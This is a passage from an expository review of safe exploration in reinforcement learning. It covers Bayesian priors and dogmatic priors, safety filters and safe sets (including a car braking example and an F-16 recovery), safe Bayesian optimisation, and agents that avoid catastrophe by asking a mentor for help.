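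This guarantee is weaker than it may seem because it compares Mentee's value with what the mentor could achieve from Mentee's current position. If Mentee falls into a trap, it still meets the guarantee, since the mentor would be stuck in the same trap. Mentee's exploration is safe as long as the mentor is, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself while acting on its own beliefs, if it generalizes badly from what it has seen.

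### Would a Bayesian agent be safer?

If guaranteed optimality in every environment is fatal, we could ask for Bayesian optimality instead. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each world it considers possible. It updates these probabilities on what it observes and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. It explores only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. It can give the world of the heavenly toaster a tiny probability and leave the toaster alone.

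Hutter's AIXI is an idealized agent of this kind. It considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer could run it, but Cohen and colleagues use a simplified version to show how a Bayesian agent can stop exploring. One lever always gives a reward of 1/2. A second lever gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second lever never giving a reward. At the start, trying that lever once has an expected value of about 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never trying it, so exploring is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 percent sure that the lever will never give a reward. Trying again then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent gives up on the lever for good. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable, given what happens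 to agents that never give up.

So Bayesian optimality does avoid their theorem, but the agent's safety now depends on its prior. Suppose the robot with the two bottles is 99 percent sure that it is in World 1. The Bayes-optimal choice is then the left bottle, whichever world it is in. That choice is safe in World 1 but certain to destroy the robot's arms in World 2, where tossing a coin would be safer.

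A bad prior can also last forever. Leike and Hutter (2015) demonstrate this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any policy that a computer can carry out and imagine a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. Their prior gives this world 1/ε times as much weight as an ordinary universal prior does, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

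While the agent follows the policy, the punishing world and the ordinary prior make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weight. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99 percent sure that deviating leads to hell, so it values any deviation at less than 1 percent of the maximum reward. It will never deviate as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that. If the policy is to polish a spoon all day, and this earns 2 percent of the maximum reward, a robot with this prior will polish the spoon forever. A different dogmatic prior would make it throw plates forever, as long as that earned a little reward.

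Almost any behaviour is therefore close to Bayes-optimal under some prior. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes doing nothing. They also show that another standard test, Pareto optimality, excludes no policy. A policy fails that test only if some rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But for every policy and every rival, there is an environment where the policy does better.

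Leike and Hutter call dogmatic priors unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural prior. AIXI's prior depends on the length of programs, and therefore on the programming language. We could require a language that is easy to translate into an ordinary language and back, but someone would still have to choose the ordinary language. The requirement also might not exclude much, because with ε = 0.01, the language behind the dogmatic prior can imitate the ordinary one with only seven extra bits.

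The usual remedy for a bad prior is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws a world at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were the real one. This frees the agent from dogmatic priors, but Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to it. Another remedy, BayesExp, explores in bursts, and Leike and Hutter observe that it has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent has to explore to correct its prior, but if it explores enough to correct any prior, it eventually does everything it can do, including destroying itself.

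The prior might also leave out the real world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the normal case, because the real world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex, and no manageable set of hypotheses can describe all that exactly. A Bayesian agent will still update its beliefs in this case, and can become confident in a wrong model. Even if the prior includes the real world, a guarantee may depend on how much probability the prior assigns to it, as in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026).

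A sensible prior can still help an agent avoid fatal mistakes. People try new foods without testing every mushroom in the woods because they know roughly which kinds of mistakes are fatal. But they got that knowledge from sources such as their parents, other people's accidents and evolution.

### What breaks the deadlock?

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that theorists use to get around the Heaven or Hell problem into three kinds: the agent can recover from every error, it has prior knowledge of the dangers, or it can get outside help. Any one of these would solve the problem of the two bottles. They treat periodic resets as a form of recovery, but resets are worth considering separately because in practice they exclude different things than other forms of recovery do.

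Suppose first that the acid only damages the robot's arms, and a repair takes 100 steps. The robot can try either bottle, and its regret is at most about 100, however long it works afterwards. Most proofs of sublinear regret rely on this kind of recovery, so they don't cover irreversible harm such as fatal crashes or burnt-down houses.

Small violations of this assumption can have severe consequences. Cohen and colleagues compare it with the assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that relies on a bell curve often does only slightly worse on real noise, while one that relies on being able to recover can fail catastrophically. Kosoy notes that algorithms with sublinear regret in broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose a robot picks one of four actions at random 5 percent of the time, and one of the four is fatal in a situation it meets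 once a day. Its risk of being destroyed is 1.25 percent each day and 99 percent over a year. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) points out that the convergence proof for Q-learning, one of the best-known learning algorithms, requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, but that an agent that explores every part of a maze with traps will get stuck in one.

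With periodic resets, an agent can make a fatal error and still learn from it. If the robot starts each day with new arms, it loses at most one day's reward before it learns which bottle to use. In games and simulators, such failures do no harm. In a real house, the manufacturer can replace a robot that has flooded the kitchen, but that doesn't undo the flood. A simulation also can't always be trusted to reproduce every relevant detail of the physical world. Kosoy gives the examples of spaceship control, surgery and rescue.

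With prior knowledge, the robot needs no trial, because someone has labelled the bottles or given it a policy known to be safe. Liaw and Plaut assume a minimal version, in which the agent has no mentor but can always safely do nothing. Kosoy argues that prior knowledge isn't a very strong assumption for tasks people can already do, because people have the knowledge and the difficulty is in transferring it to the machine. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down.

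Recorded experience can supply some of what people can't write down. Chowdhury and colleagues' planner learns from recordings of earlier episodes how long it takes to get from one situation to another. No robot in the recordings ever climbs out of the ice, so the planner learns to treat falling in as permanent, even though nobody labelled it a failure. But it can learn this only if some robot has already fallen in. Neither labels nor recordings would help with a danger that is new to everyone, such as the self-heating mug in the dishwater.

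The robot can solve the bottle problem with outside help by asking the housekeeper once which bottle to use, watching, and doing the same from then on. Kosoy proves regret bounds for agents that can ask in this way, as do Plaut and colleagues. The method requires someone who can answer in time and whose own choices are safe. It therefore doesn't work in emergencies that develop faster than a person can respond, or in places where nobody knows the dangers.

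The form of the help matters too. A supervisor who only vetoes proposed actions has to recognize the dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues believe that in complex environments a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions just because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognize them as dangerous. For example, a housekeeper may have avoided producing a toxic gas only because they never thought of mixing two particular cleaning products, and might well approve the mixture if a robot proposed it.

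## How can an agent stay safe when the dangers are specified in advance?

The kitchen robot doesn't have to guess which bottle under the sink to use if someone has labelled them. Similarly, control engineers usually know what must not happen, such as an aircraft hitting the ground, and roughly how the machine responds to its controls. Their standard solution is a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could make a failure unavoidable. The proposals can come from a person, a conventional controller or a learning agent.

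*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that saved a pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The filter, which did not need any information about why the pilot had stopped flying, then automatically rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

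### Why checking one step ahead is too late

For a car heading for a wall, the state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v. The failure set F contains every state in which d is negative, meaning the car has gone into the wall.

The simplest safeguard would check ten times a second whether the next step leads into F, and brake if it does. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 m between checks, so this safeguard first brakes when the wall is less than 2 m away. If the brakes can slow the car at a rate b of 5 m/s², the distance it needs to stop is

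v²/(2b) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m.

The car therefore hits the wall at more than 19 m/s. For the last 40 m, it could no longer avoid failing, although it had not failed yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies every constraint at that moment but is certain to crash.

So the agent has to stay within a smaller set of states, called a safe set. A safe set contains no failure states, and in each of its states at least one action is certain to keep the agent in the set. An agent that starts in a safe set can stay there forever by choosing such an action at every step. Any union of safe sets is also a safe set, because an action that keeps the agent in one of them also keeps it in the union. The union of all safe sets is therefore the largest safe set.

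Oh and colleagues prove that every fixed policy has a nonzero probability of failing if it starts outside the largest safe set. If some policy had zero probability of failing from such a state, the states from which it had zero probability of failing would form a safe set. Adding them to the largest safe set would produce a larger safe set, which is impossible.

In principle, we can find the largest safe set by elimination. We start with every state outside F, remove each state from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeat until nothing changes. Suppose the car chooses an action once a second. Under full braking from 20 m/s, it covers 17.5 m in the first second, then 12.5 m, 7.5 m and 2.5 m. For a car starting at 20 m/s, the first round removes all distances below 17.5 m, because the car would crash within a second whatever it did. The next three rounds raise this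 cutoff to 30 m, 37.5 m and 40 m, where it stays. The same procedure at other speeds shows that the car is safe if and only if d is at least v²/(2b).

### The filter

The filter allows any action that is certain to keep the agent in the largest safe set, and replaces any other action with one that is. Oh and colleagues call such a filter perfect, or least restrictive, because it intervenes only when necessary.

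Suppose the filter checks ten times a second, and the car is 43 m from the wall at 20 m/s. Holding that speed would bring it to 41 m, where it could still stop in time, so the filter allows this. Accelerating at 5 m/s² would bring it to just under 41 m at 20.5 m/s, where it would need 42 m to stop, so the filter blocks this. At the next check, at 41 m, even holding the speed is unsafe, so the filter brakes.

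The filter does not depend on how the agent chooses its proposals. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to verify the filter again when they change the main controller, and that a more complex controller doesn't make the filter harder to verify. This is especially useful for a learning agent, whose policy may change every day.

Now suppose the engineers know only that the brakes provide at least 3 m/s², because the road may be wet. To be certain of stopping, the car needs 20²/(2 × 3), or about 67 m. The filter remains safe on a dry road, but it makes the car start braking about 27 m earlier than necessary. At 40 m from the wall, it allows a speed of only 15.5 m/s instead of 20.

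### Three ways to build a filter

The rule for the car fits on one line because the car has only two variables and one obvious emergency action. For more complicated machines, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes three main methods, which differ in how they represent the safe set.

Reachability analysis computes the safe set explicitly before the machine starts, by working backward from the failure states on a grid. The result comes close to the largest safe set, but the method needs a model of the dynamics everywhere on the grid, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the car, with two variables, needs 10,000 grid points, and a machine with six variables needs a trillion. The practical limit is about six continuous variables, according to Oh and colleagues.

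A control barrier function is a formula that gives each state a score, b(x), which is zero or more throughout a safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast the score can fall. For example, it might require that

b(next state) ≥ 0.9 × b(current state).

A positive score that loses at most a tenth of its value per step can approach zero but never become negative. For the car with good brakes, a suitable score is d − v²/10, the distance left after an emergency stop. At 50 m and 20 m/s, the score is 10 m. Holding the speed for a tenth of a second would reduce it to 8 m, below the 9 m allowed, so the filter brakes at about 2.5 m/s² and the score falls to 9 m. The perfect filter would not have intervened yet, but it would have had to brake at full force later.

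This method needs only one step of prediction while the machine is running, and for many systems the calculation is quick. But Schoellig and colleagues note that finding a valid formula is generally hard for nonlinear systems, and that the formulas engineers find usually cover only part of the largest safe set.

A predictive safety filter avoids computing the large set. At each step it searches for a plan that begins with the proposed action, or something close to it, and ends within a fixed time in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe. For the car, these could be the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall. If a plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step, because the car can follow the rest of the old plan and then stay where it is. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so a plan that covers only a few seconds is enough to guarantee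 safety forever.

Hobbs and colleagues give examples of suitable end states for machines that can't simply stop. An aircraft can circle in clear air, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.

However, the car needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so if the filter plans only three seconds ahead, it can't certify any speed above 15 m/s, even on an empty road. Longer plans remove this limit but require more computation at every step, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become less accurate further into the future.

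All three methods have versions for imperfect models. Reachability analysis can assume the worst possible disturbance at every moment. Barrier conditions can account for uncertainty in the model, and a predictive filter can keep its plans further from the obstacle. Each version requires a limit on how wrong the model can be, like the 3 m/s² for the wet road.

### Does a filter hold back learning?

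Engineers have often found that filters interfere with performance. In some earlier systems, the policy didn't account for its filter and kept proposing unsafe actions, so the machine jerked back and forth between the policy's choices and the filter's corrections.

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the agent's performance in the long run if the agent trains with it from the start. They treat the filter as part of the environment. Suppose the car is 40 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and the agent proposes full throttle. The filter brakes instead, and the agent observes the results of braking. The agent is then learning in an ordinary MDP in which choosing full throttle at that point slows the car down.

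Every action passes through the filter, so the agent stays in the safe set during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. The filtered environment is an ordinary MDP, so algorithms that converge in ordinary MDPs also converge here. The filter allows every safe action and no others, so choosing the best action in the filtered environment is the same as choosing the best safe action in the original one. The same equations therefore define the best achievable value of each state in both problems. As long as the filter stays on, a policy within ε of the best in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy in the original.

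Apart from some technical conditions, the proof assumes the following:

- A perfect filter exists and does not change.
- The largest safe set is not empty, and every training run starts in it.
- The dynamics and the rewards stay the same over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm's own conditions, such as sufficient exploration, also hold in the filtered environment.

The safety guarantee depends mostly on the first assumption. A filter designed for wet roads also keeps the car safe on dry ones, but it prevents the agent from ever learning to drive at 20 m/s when it is 50 m from the wall, which is safe with good brakes. The theorem also gives no bound on how long learning takes. And the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself. If the filter replaces full throttle with braking, the agent gets the same result whichever it proposes, so switching off the filter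 after training could be disastrous.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulations for comparing safe learning methods. In the first, a small car had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the second, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible while staying inside a square wall. The agent received 72 sensor readings in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for a grid, so they trained neural networks to approximate the boundary of the safe set and to act as a fallback policy.

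They built two filters from these networks. One relied on the network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came safely to a near stop. For comparison, they trained one agent with a standard method for cost budgets, and another whose run ended when it violated a constraint. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second.

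The agent with the simulating filter had no violations in any run. The agent whose filter relied on the network's estimate had some, though fewer than either unfiltered agent. Both filtered agents earned final rewards at least as high as those of the unfiltered agents. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter also learned faster, probably because it wasted no time on crashes.

These counts cover only the time when the agents were learning their tasks. Training the fallback policy took another 2 million steps in the simulator, where crashes do no harm. The simulating filter also had an advantage because the world it had to predict was itself a simulation. Its perfect record supports the theorem, but the other filter's violations better indicate what happens when a filter is only approximately right.

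### Widening the safe set from a safe start

A filter needs an accurate model of the machine, which engineers may not have if the machine is new. The agent then has to find the boundary of the safe set without crossing it.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, solved a simpler version of this problem, in which one trial does not affect the next. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the setting that maximizes an unknown function while keeping every value it samples above a safety threshold. One of their tests was on spinal cord stimulation, a treatment in which a badly chosen setting could hurt the patient. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a range of error for every untried setting. The range is usually narrower near settings it has already tried.

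A one-dimensional example shows how the safe set grows. Suppose the robot already carries a tray of glasses at a safe speed and wants to go faster. Let x be the increase in speed, and let g(x) be the safety margin, which becomes negative when the glasses fall over. The robot knows that g(0) = 1 and that the margin changes by at most 2 for each unit of x. In the worst case,

g(x) = 1 − 2x,

which stays at or above zero up to x = 0.5. The robot can therefore try 0.5 without risk. Suppose it measures a margin of 0.8 there, much better than the worst case of zero. By the same reasoning, it can now go up by another 0.8/2 = 0.4, to x = 0.9. If the measurement could be wrong by 0.1, the robot can rely on a margin of only 0.7 and can go no further than 0.85.

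*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints at once. This version can tune a real robot's parameters without failures because it never tries parameters it can't certify as safe.

The method depends on the assumed limit on the slope. If the robot assumed a slope of at most 1 when the true limit was 2, it would certify speeds up to x = 1 at the start, even though the glasses might fall at any speed above 0.5. If it assumed 10, it could certify only speeds up to 0.1 and would progress very slowly. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) observes that most methods use such regularity assumptions in a way that adds a critical parameter someone has to set, and proposes a criterion based directly on the Gaussian process instead.

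Even with the right slope, some safe settings are out of reach. Suppose the tray resonates at certain speeds, so that the glasses fall over if x is between 1.2 and 1.5 but are perfectly stable above 1.5. From a measurement at any x below 1.2, the robot can certify speeds up to x + g(x)/2. But the margin has to fall to zero by 1.2 at a slope of at most 2, so g(x) is at most 2(1.2 − x). Therefore

x + g(x)/2 ≤ x + (1.2 − x) = 1.2.

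The robot will never certify a speed beyond the gap, however many measurements it makes, even if the best speed is 1.8. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only that SafeOpt converges to the best setting it can reach under the safety constraints. To use the faster speeds, the robot would need someone to tell it that one of them is safe.

### When the agent doesn't know how it moves

A robot exploring a building has to travel to its next location rather than select it directly, and a location may be harmless in itself but impossible to leave. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes how Turchetta and colleagues adapted the approach to exploring an environment in 2016. Turchetta and colleagues' agent uses its observations to become confident that nearby unvisited states are safe, and so explores the part of the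 environment it can reach safely.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* that work of this kind commonly assumes the agent can go exactly where it wants to measure. An agent that doesn't know its own dynamics can't do that, because it doesn't know where its actions will take it.

Yang and colleagues represent this ignorance by giving each state and action a set of possible next states. An action counts as safe only if every possible next state is safe. For example, a car whose braking power is uncertain must stay far from the wall. Testing the brakes at low speed rules out the worst possibilities at that speed. If braking must be similar at slightly higher speeds, the test also rules out some possibilities there, and some states that were too risky now count as safe. The car can then collect data in those states and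 repeat the process.

The process stops at what Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium, where the safe zone is the largest the model allows and the model is the most accurate that data from the zone allow. They also prove that some assumption of continuity is necessary. To enlarge the zone, the agent has to rule out some possible outcome of an action outside the zone, but all its data come from inside. Without a connection between the two, the agent can't use the data to rule anything out.

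Their algorithm violated no constraints in their tests, but how much of the safe zone it found depended heavily on its starting assumptions. One test used a simple system with a position and a velocity on a grid of whole numbers, where the true limit on the slope was 1.73. The algorithm found the entire largest safe zone in 8 rounds with that limit and in 10 rounds with an assumed limit of 1.90. With 2.00, it stopped after 2 rounds and had found only about 1 percent of the zone. The starting region mattered just as much. When the researchers reduced the region in which the algorithm knew the dynamics exactly, it stopped at less than half a percent of the zone. In a simulated pendulum with the standard settings, it found about 52 percent of the largest safe zone.

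Engineers rarely know the true limit, so Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate and lowering it until exploration succeeds, but never below the true value. They also say that data from the real system can help to estimate the limit. However, the steepest slope in the data is only a lower bound on the true steepest slope, so data can show that an estimate is too low but not that it is high enough. An engineer who keeps lowering the estimate until the agent makes progress therefore can't tell when to stop.

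Prajapat and colleagues go further by proving that exploration finishes in finite time without resets. Their agent keeps a set of all the models consistent with its data. It considers only plans that satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe set under every one of these models. From these, it picks a plan that at least one model predicts will pass through a state where the dynamics are still uncertain. If the agent reaches that state, it can make an informative measurement there, and if it ends up elsewhere, it still learns how that model was wrong from the difference between the predicted and actual paths.

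With high probability, the agent satisfies the constraints at all times and eventually learns enough to certify almost every safe policy it can reach. Here too, it cannot reach safe policies if getting to them would require passing through unsafe ones.

A second version of the algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as much as it needs to earn a good reward. In simulations of a racing car and of a drone flying a heart-shaped course, its cumulative regret was about a tenth that of either an agent that never updated its model or one that explored first and then pursued its task. Prajapat and colleagues also prove that for two common kinds of Gaussian process, the number of samples any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall in performance. Halving the shortfall therefore takes at least four times as many samples.

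### Starting from a cautious policy

Sometimes engineers can't describe a safe set but do have a cautious policy, perhaps from a simulator or old recordings. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), uses such a policy as a fallback. It guarantees a limit on expected cost rather than keeping the agent out of a failure set.

At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. If the estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the agent can take the action. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over. As the agent's model improves, the estimates become less pessimistic and the cautious policy takes over less often.

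The agent plans its behaviour in simulated runs on the learned model. A run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn from there. The agent therefore has an incentive to avoid triggering the cautious policy whenever it can safely do better alone.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within its budget in every episode and its cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Some earlier methods with safety guarantees allowed arbitrarily poor performance during exploration, as long as the final policy was good. In experiments, SOOPER stayed within its budget in all five tasks where the real dynamics differed from those the cautious policy was trained on. It also learned on a real remote-controlled racing car that had to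 get past three tyres. Over five repetitions, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout.

A budget for expected cost can still permit a rare catastrophe, just as it permitted the occasional kitchen fire. SOOPER also needs a reset after each episode. Its strongest assumption is that, from every state, the cautious fallback policy has an expected cost no higher than that of the best policy within the budget. A policy that is cautious in normal driving may not meet this condition once the car has started to skid.

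### What the engineers have to supply

All these methods require someone to say what counts as a failure. This is easy for an aircraft that must not hit the ground, but much harder for a kitchen robot that may come across a self-heating mug. SafeOpt can learn where a safety margin runs out, but someone has to choose which margin to measure, and a sensor that detects when glasses are about to tip over won't warn of a fire.

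The agent also needs a safe place to start. Yang and colleagues' algorithm stops in its first round if it can't certify anything as safe using the initial model. Prajapat and colleagues require an initial region in which a known controller can keep the agent under every plausible model, and SOOPER needs its cautious policy. Such a requirement is easy to meet for a parked car but much harder for a robot that takes over mid-task, when it may already be outside the largest safe set.

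Finally, the limits on error have to be correct. The guarantees of Prajapat and colleagues and of Wendl and colleagues hold with a probability that the designers can choose, say 99 percent. The remaining 1 percent covers misleading data, but not the possibility that the designers set the wrong limit on how complicated the dynamics can be. Suppose engineers test a car's brakes on wet roads and always measure a deceleration of at least 3 m/s², but never test them on ice. If the brakes provide only 1 m/s² on an icy road, the car needs 200 m to stop from 20 m/s. The filter will start braking 67 m from the wall, as designed, and the car will hit it at about 16 m/s.

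## Can asking for help replace knowledge of the dangers?

Nobody can list everything that might go wrong in a kitchen, but many kitchens have someone who has worked there for years without a disaster. A robot that can't tell the washing-up liquid from the acid could ask that person. If the robot asked about every plate, though, it would save them no work, so it has to decide when it can manage alone, and a wrong decision could be fatal.

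### A mentor who is merely sane

Kosoy's 2019 paper was, to its author's knowledge, the first to prove a regret bound for an agent that asks for help to avoid traps. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent either acts or delegates to a mentor at each step. If it delegates, the mentor chooses the action, and the agent observes that action and the state it leads to.

In every state, the mentor must avoid actions that destroy long-run value, which rules out entering traps, and must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some number ε. Kosoy calls such a mentor ε-sane. An earlier version of the theory required the optimal action to be the mentor's most likely one, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* calls a rather strong assumption.

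The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses. Each describes both how the world works and how the mentor behaves. The agent then repeats the following steps:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and for a fixed period it plans to follow the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it hasn't yet discarded. If the mentor would never take the planned action under one of them, the agent delegates.
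3. It updates its beliefs on what it observes, and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, it spends the rest of the period taking only actions that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis. When there is no such action, it delegates to the mentor.

Suppose the housekeeper washes up with plain water nine times in ten and with the harmless bottle otherwise. The robot has two hypotheses, that the left bottle is the harmless one and that the right bottle is. It draws the first and plans to use the left bottle. Under the second, the housekeeper would never touch that bottle, so the robot delegates. If the housekeeper uses water, the robot learns nothing about the bottles and asks again at the next step. After ten requests on average, the housekeeper picks up the left bottle. The robot then discards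 the second hypothesis and uses the left bottle from then on. It now does better than the housekeeper, who still usually uses water.

As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the agent acts alone only when the real mentor might do the same, so its actions are safe. To prove that delegation becomes rare, Kosoy tracks the agent's uncertainty. It starts at ln N, and each delegation reduces it on average by at least an amount proportional to ηε, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(ηε).

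Kosoy's agent takes some risk, because it might discard the true hypothesis by accident. With N hypotheses and a threshold of η, the probability of this is at most η(N − 1). For 100 hypotheses and η = 0.001, this bound is just under 10 percent. Lowering η to 0.0001 reduces the bound to about 1 percent but allows ten times as many delegations.

Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. With suitable settings, the regret (how far the agent's total reward falls short of the best possible policy's) grows at most as H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows at most as H^(1/4). If H is a million, and ignoring constants, the regret is at most about 32,000 points and the agent delegates at most about 32 times.

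In the worst case, though, both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses N as N^(3/2). With 100 hypotheses they are a thousand times larger, so the bound on regret exceeds the million points available. That bound is informative only when H is above roughly a trillion. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and that one hypothesis is correct about both the world and the mentor. In a real kitchen, no two stacks of plates are exactly alike, and nobody could write a hundred complete descriptions of the house and the housekeeper and be sure that one was right.

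### Why occasional questions can fail

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues do without the list of hypotheses. Their agent relies on the similarity between situations instead. They describe a situation as a point x in a space of n dimensions, one for each feature. Let π(x) be the mentor's action in x, and let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a there. Local generalization is the assumption that, for some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

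|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in this one. If L is 1 and the situations are 0.01 apart, copying adds at most one percentage point of risk.

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's rate of asking tends to zero, in the worst case its regret tends to 1 as the run gets longer. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is certain to survive.

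For example, suppose the robot has to wash glasses either by hand or in the dishwasher, and the only feature that matters is thickness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Divide the scale into 10,000 narrow bands. In each band, a coin toss has decided which method is perfectly safe. The other method is harmless at the edges of the band, and its risk rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. This satisfies local generalization with L = 1. But because both methods are harmless at the edges, the robot can't infer from one band which method is safe in the next.

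The housekeeper knows the right method for every band. The robot washes a million glasses of random thickness and asks the housekeeper 100 times, so it has to guess in at least 9,900 bands. It chooses wrongly about 495,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. These risks add up to about 12.4, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is less than 1 in 200,000.

A robot that asked 10,000 well-placed questions could learn this particular pattern, but for every schedule of questions there is a harder pattern. Plaut and colleagues set the number of bands to the geometric mean of the number of questions and the number of steps. This gives far more bands than the robot can ask about, but few enough that mistakes remain dangerous. If there were as many bands as steps, each mistake would carry so little risk that even a robot that was always wrong would have at least a 60 percent chance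 of surviving. The result holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

### When help is enough

The robot fails because the housekeeper's behaviour consists of thousands of unrelated facts. Real housekeepers presumably follow simpler rules, such as washing by hand any glass thinner than some limit c. A robot that knew the rule had this form would need only a few answers to estimate c.

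Learning theorists measure the complexity of a class of policies by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of situations on which the policies can produce every possible pattern of answers. The rules about thin glasses have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule puts the thinner of two glasses in the dishwasher and washes the thicker one by hand. The policies in the example with bands can produce any pattern across 10,000 glasses, so their VC dimension is 10,000, and it grows without limit as the run gets longer.

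Plaut and colleagues prove that asking for help is enough if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated. The second condition prevents an adversary from always presenting glasses right at the limit c. They also prove it for adversarially chosen situations, but only if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement that even the rules about thin glasses don't meet.

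The algorithm gives a weight to each of many candidate policies. When a new glass arrives, it picks an action at random, with probability proportional to the total weight of the policies that favour that action. If it picks the dishwasher, the robot searches its record of earlier answers for the most similar glass that the housekeeper put in the dishwasher. If that glass is within a set distance of the new one, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the housekeeper, follows the answer, and records it.

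Only precedents for the same action count. Remembering that the housekeeper washed a nearly identical glass by hand gives the robot no evidence that the dishwasher is safe. If the nearest dishwasher precedent is 0.3 away and the limit is 0.001, the robot asks for help.

The robot also asks for help at random moments to correct the weights. In one version of the algorithm, it cuts the weight of each policy that predicted the wrong answer to about 37 percent of its previous value, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

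The robot makes few mistakes because the class of policies is assumed to be learnable, and the assumption of local generalization means that each mistake adds at most L times the distance limit to its total risk. For a million steps in one dimension, the settings in the group's 2025 paper give a distance limit of 0.001 and about 32,000 random questions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the robot makes about 32 mistakes, which together add at most 0.032L. Over 100 million steps, the distance limit falls to 0.0001, so although the robot makes about 100 mistakes, they add at most 0.01L in total.

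Without local generalization, a single mistake could be fatal, so the agent would have to make none. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even with a finite VC dimension and a distribution of situations that is not too concentrated.

### From survival to high reward

A robot that survives may still do its job badly. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to an agent that must also earn reward, in environments with traps and no resets. They use three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

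The first reduction starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and is told the right answer after every step. Plaut and colleagues run it on only k of the T steps, chosen at random, and ask the mentor on those steps. If the original algorithm makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, the new one makes at most (T/k) × R(k) over the whole run. For example, if the original makes at most 3 mistakes in 1,000 steps, the new one makes at most 30 in 10,000 steps when it asks the mentor on 1,000 of them.

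The second reduction adds the rule about precedents, so the agent follows the learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. This turns a limit on the number of mistakes into a limit on the risk of catastrophe.

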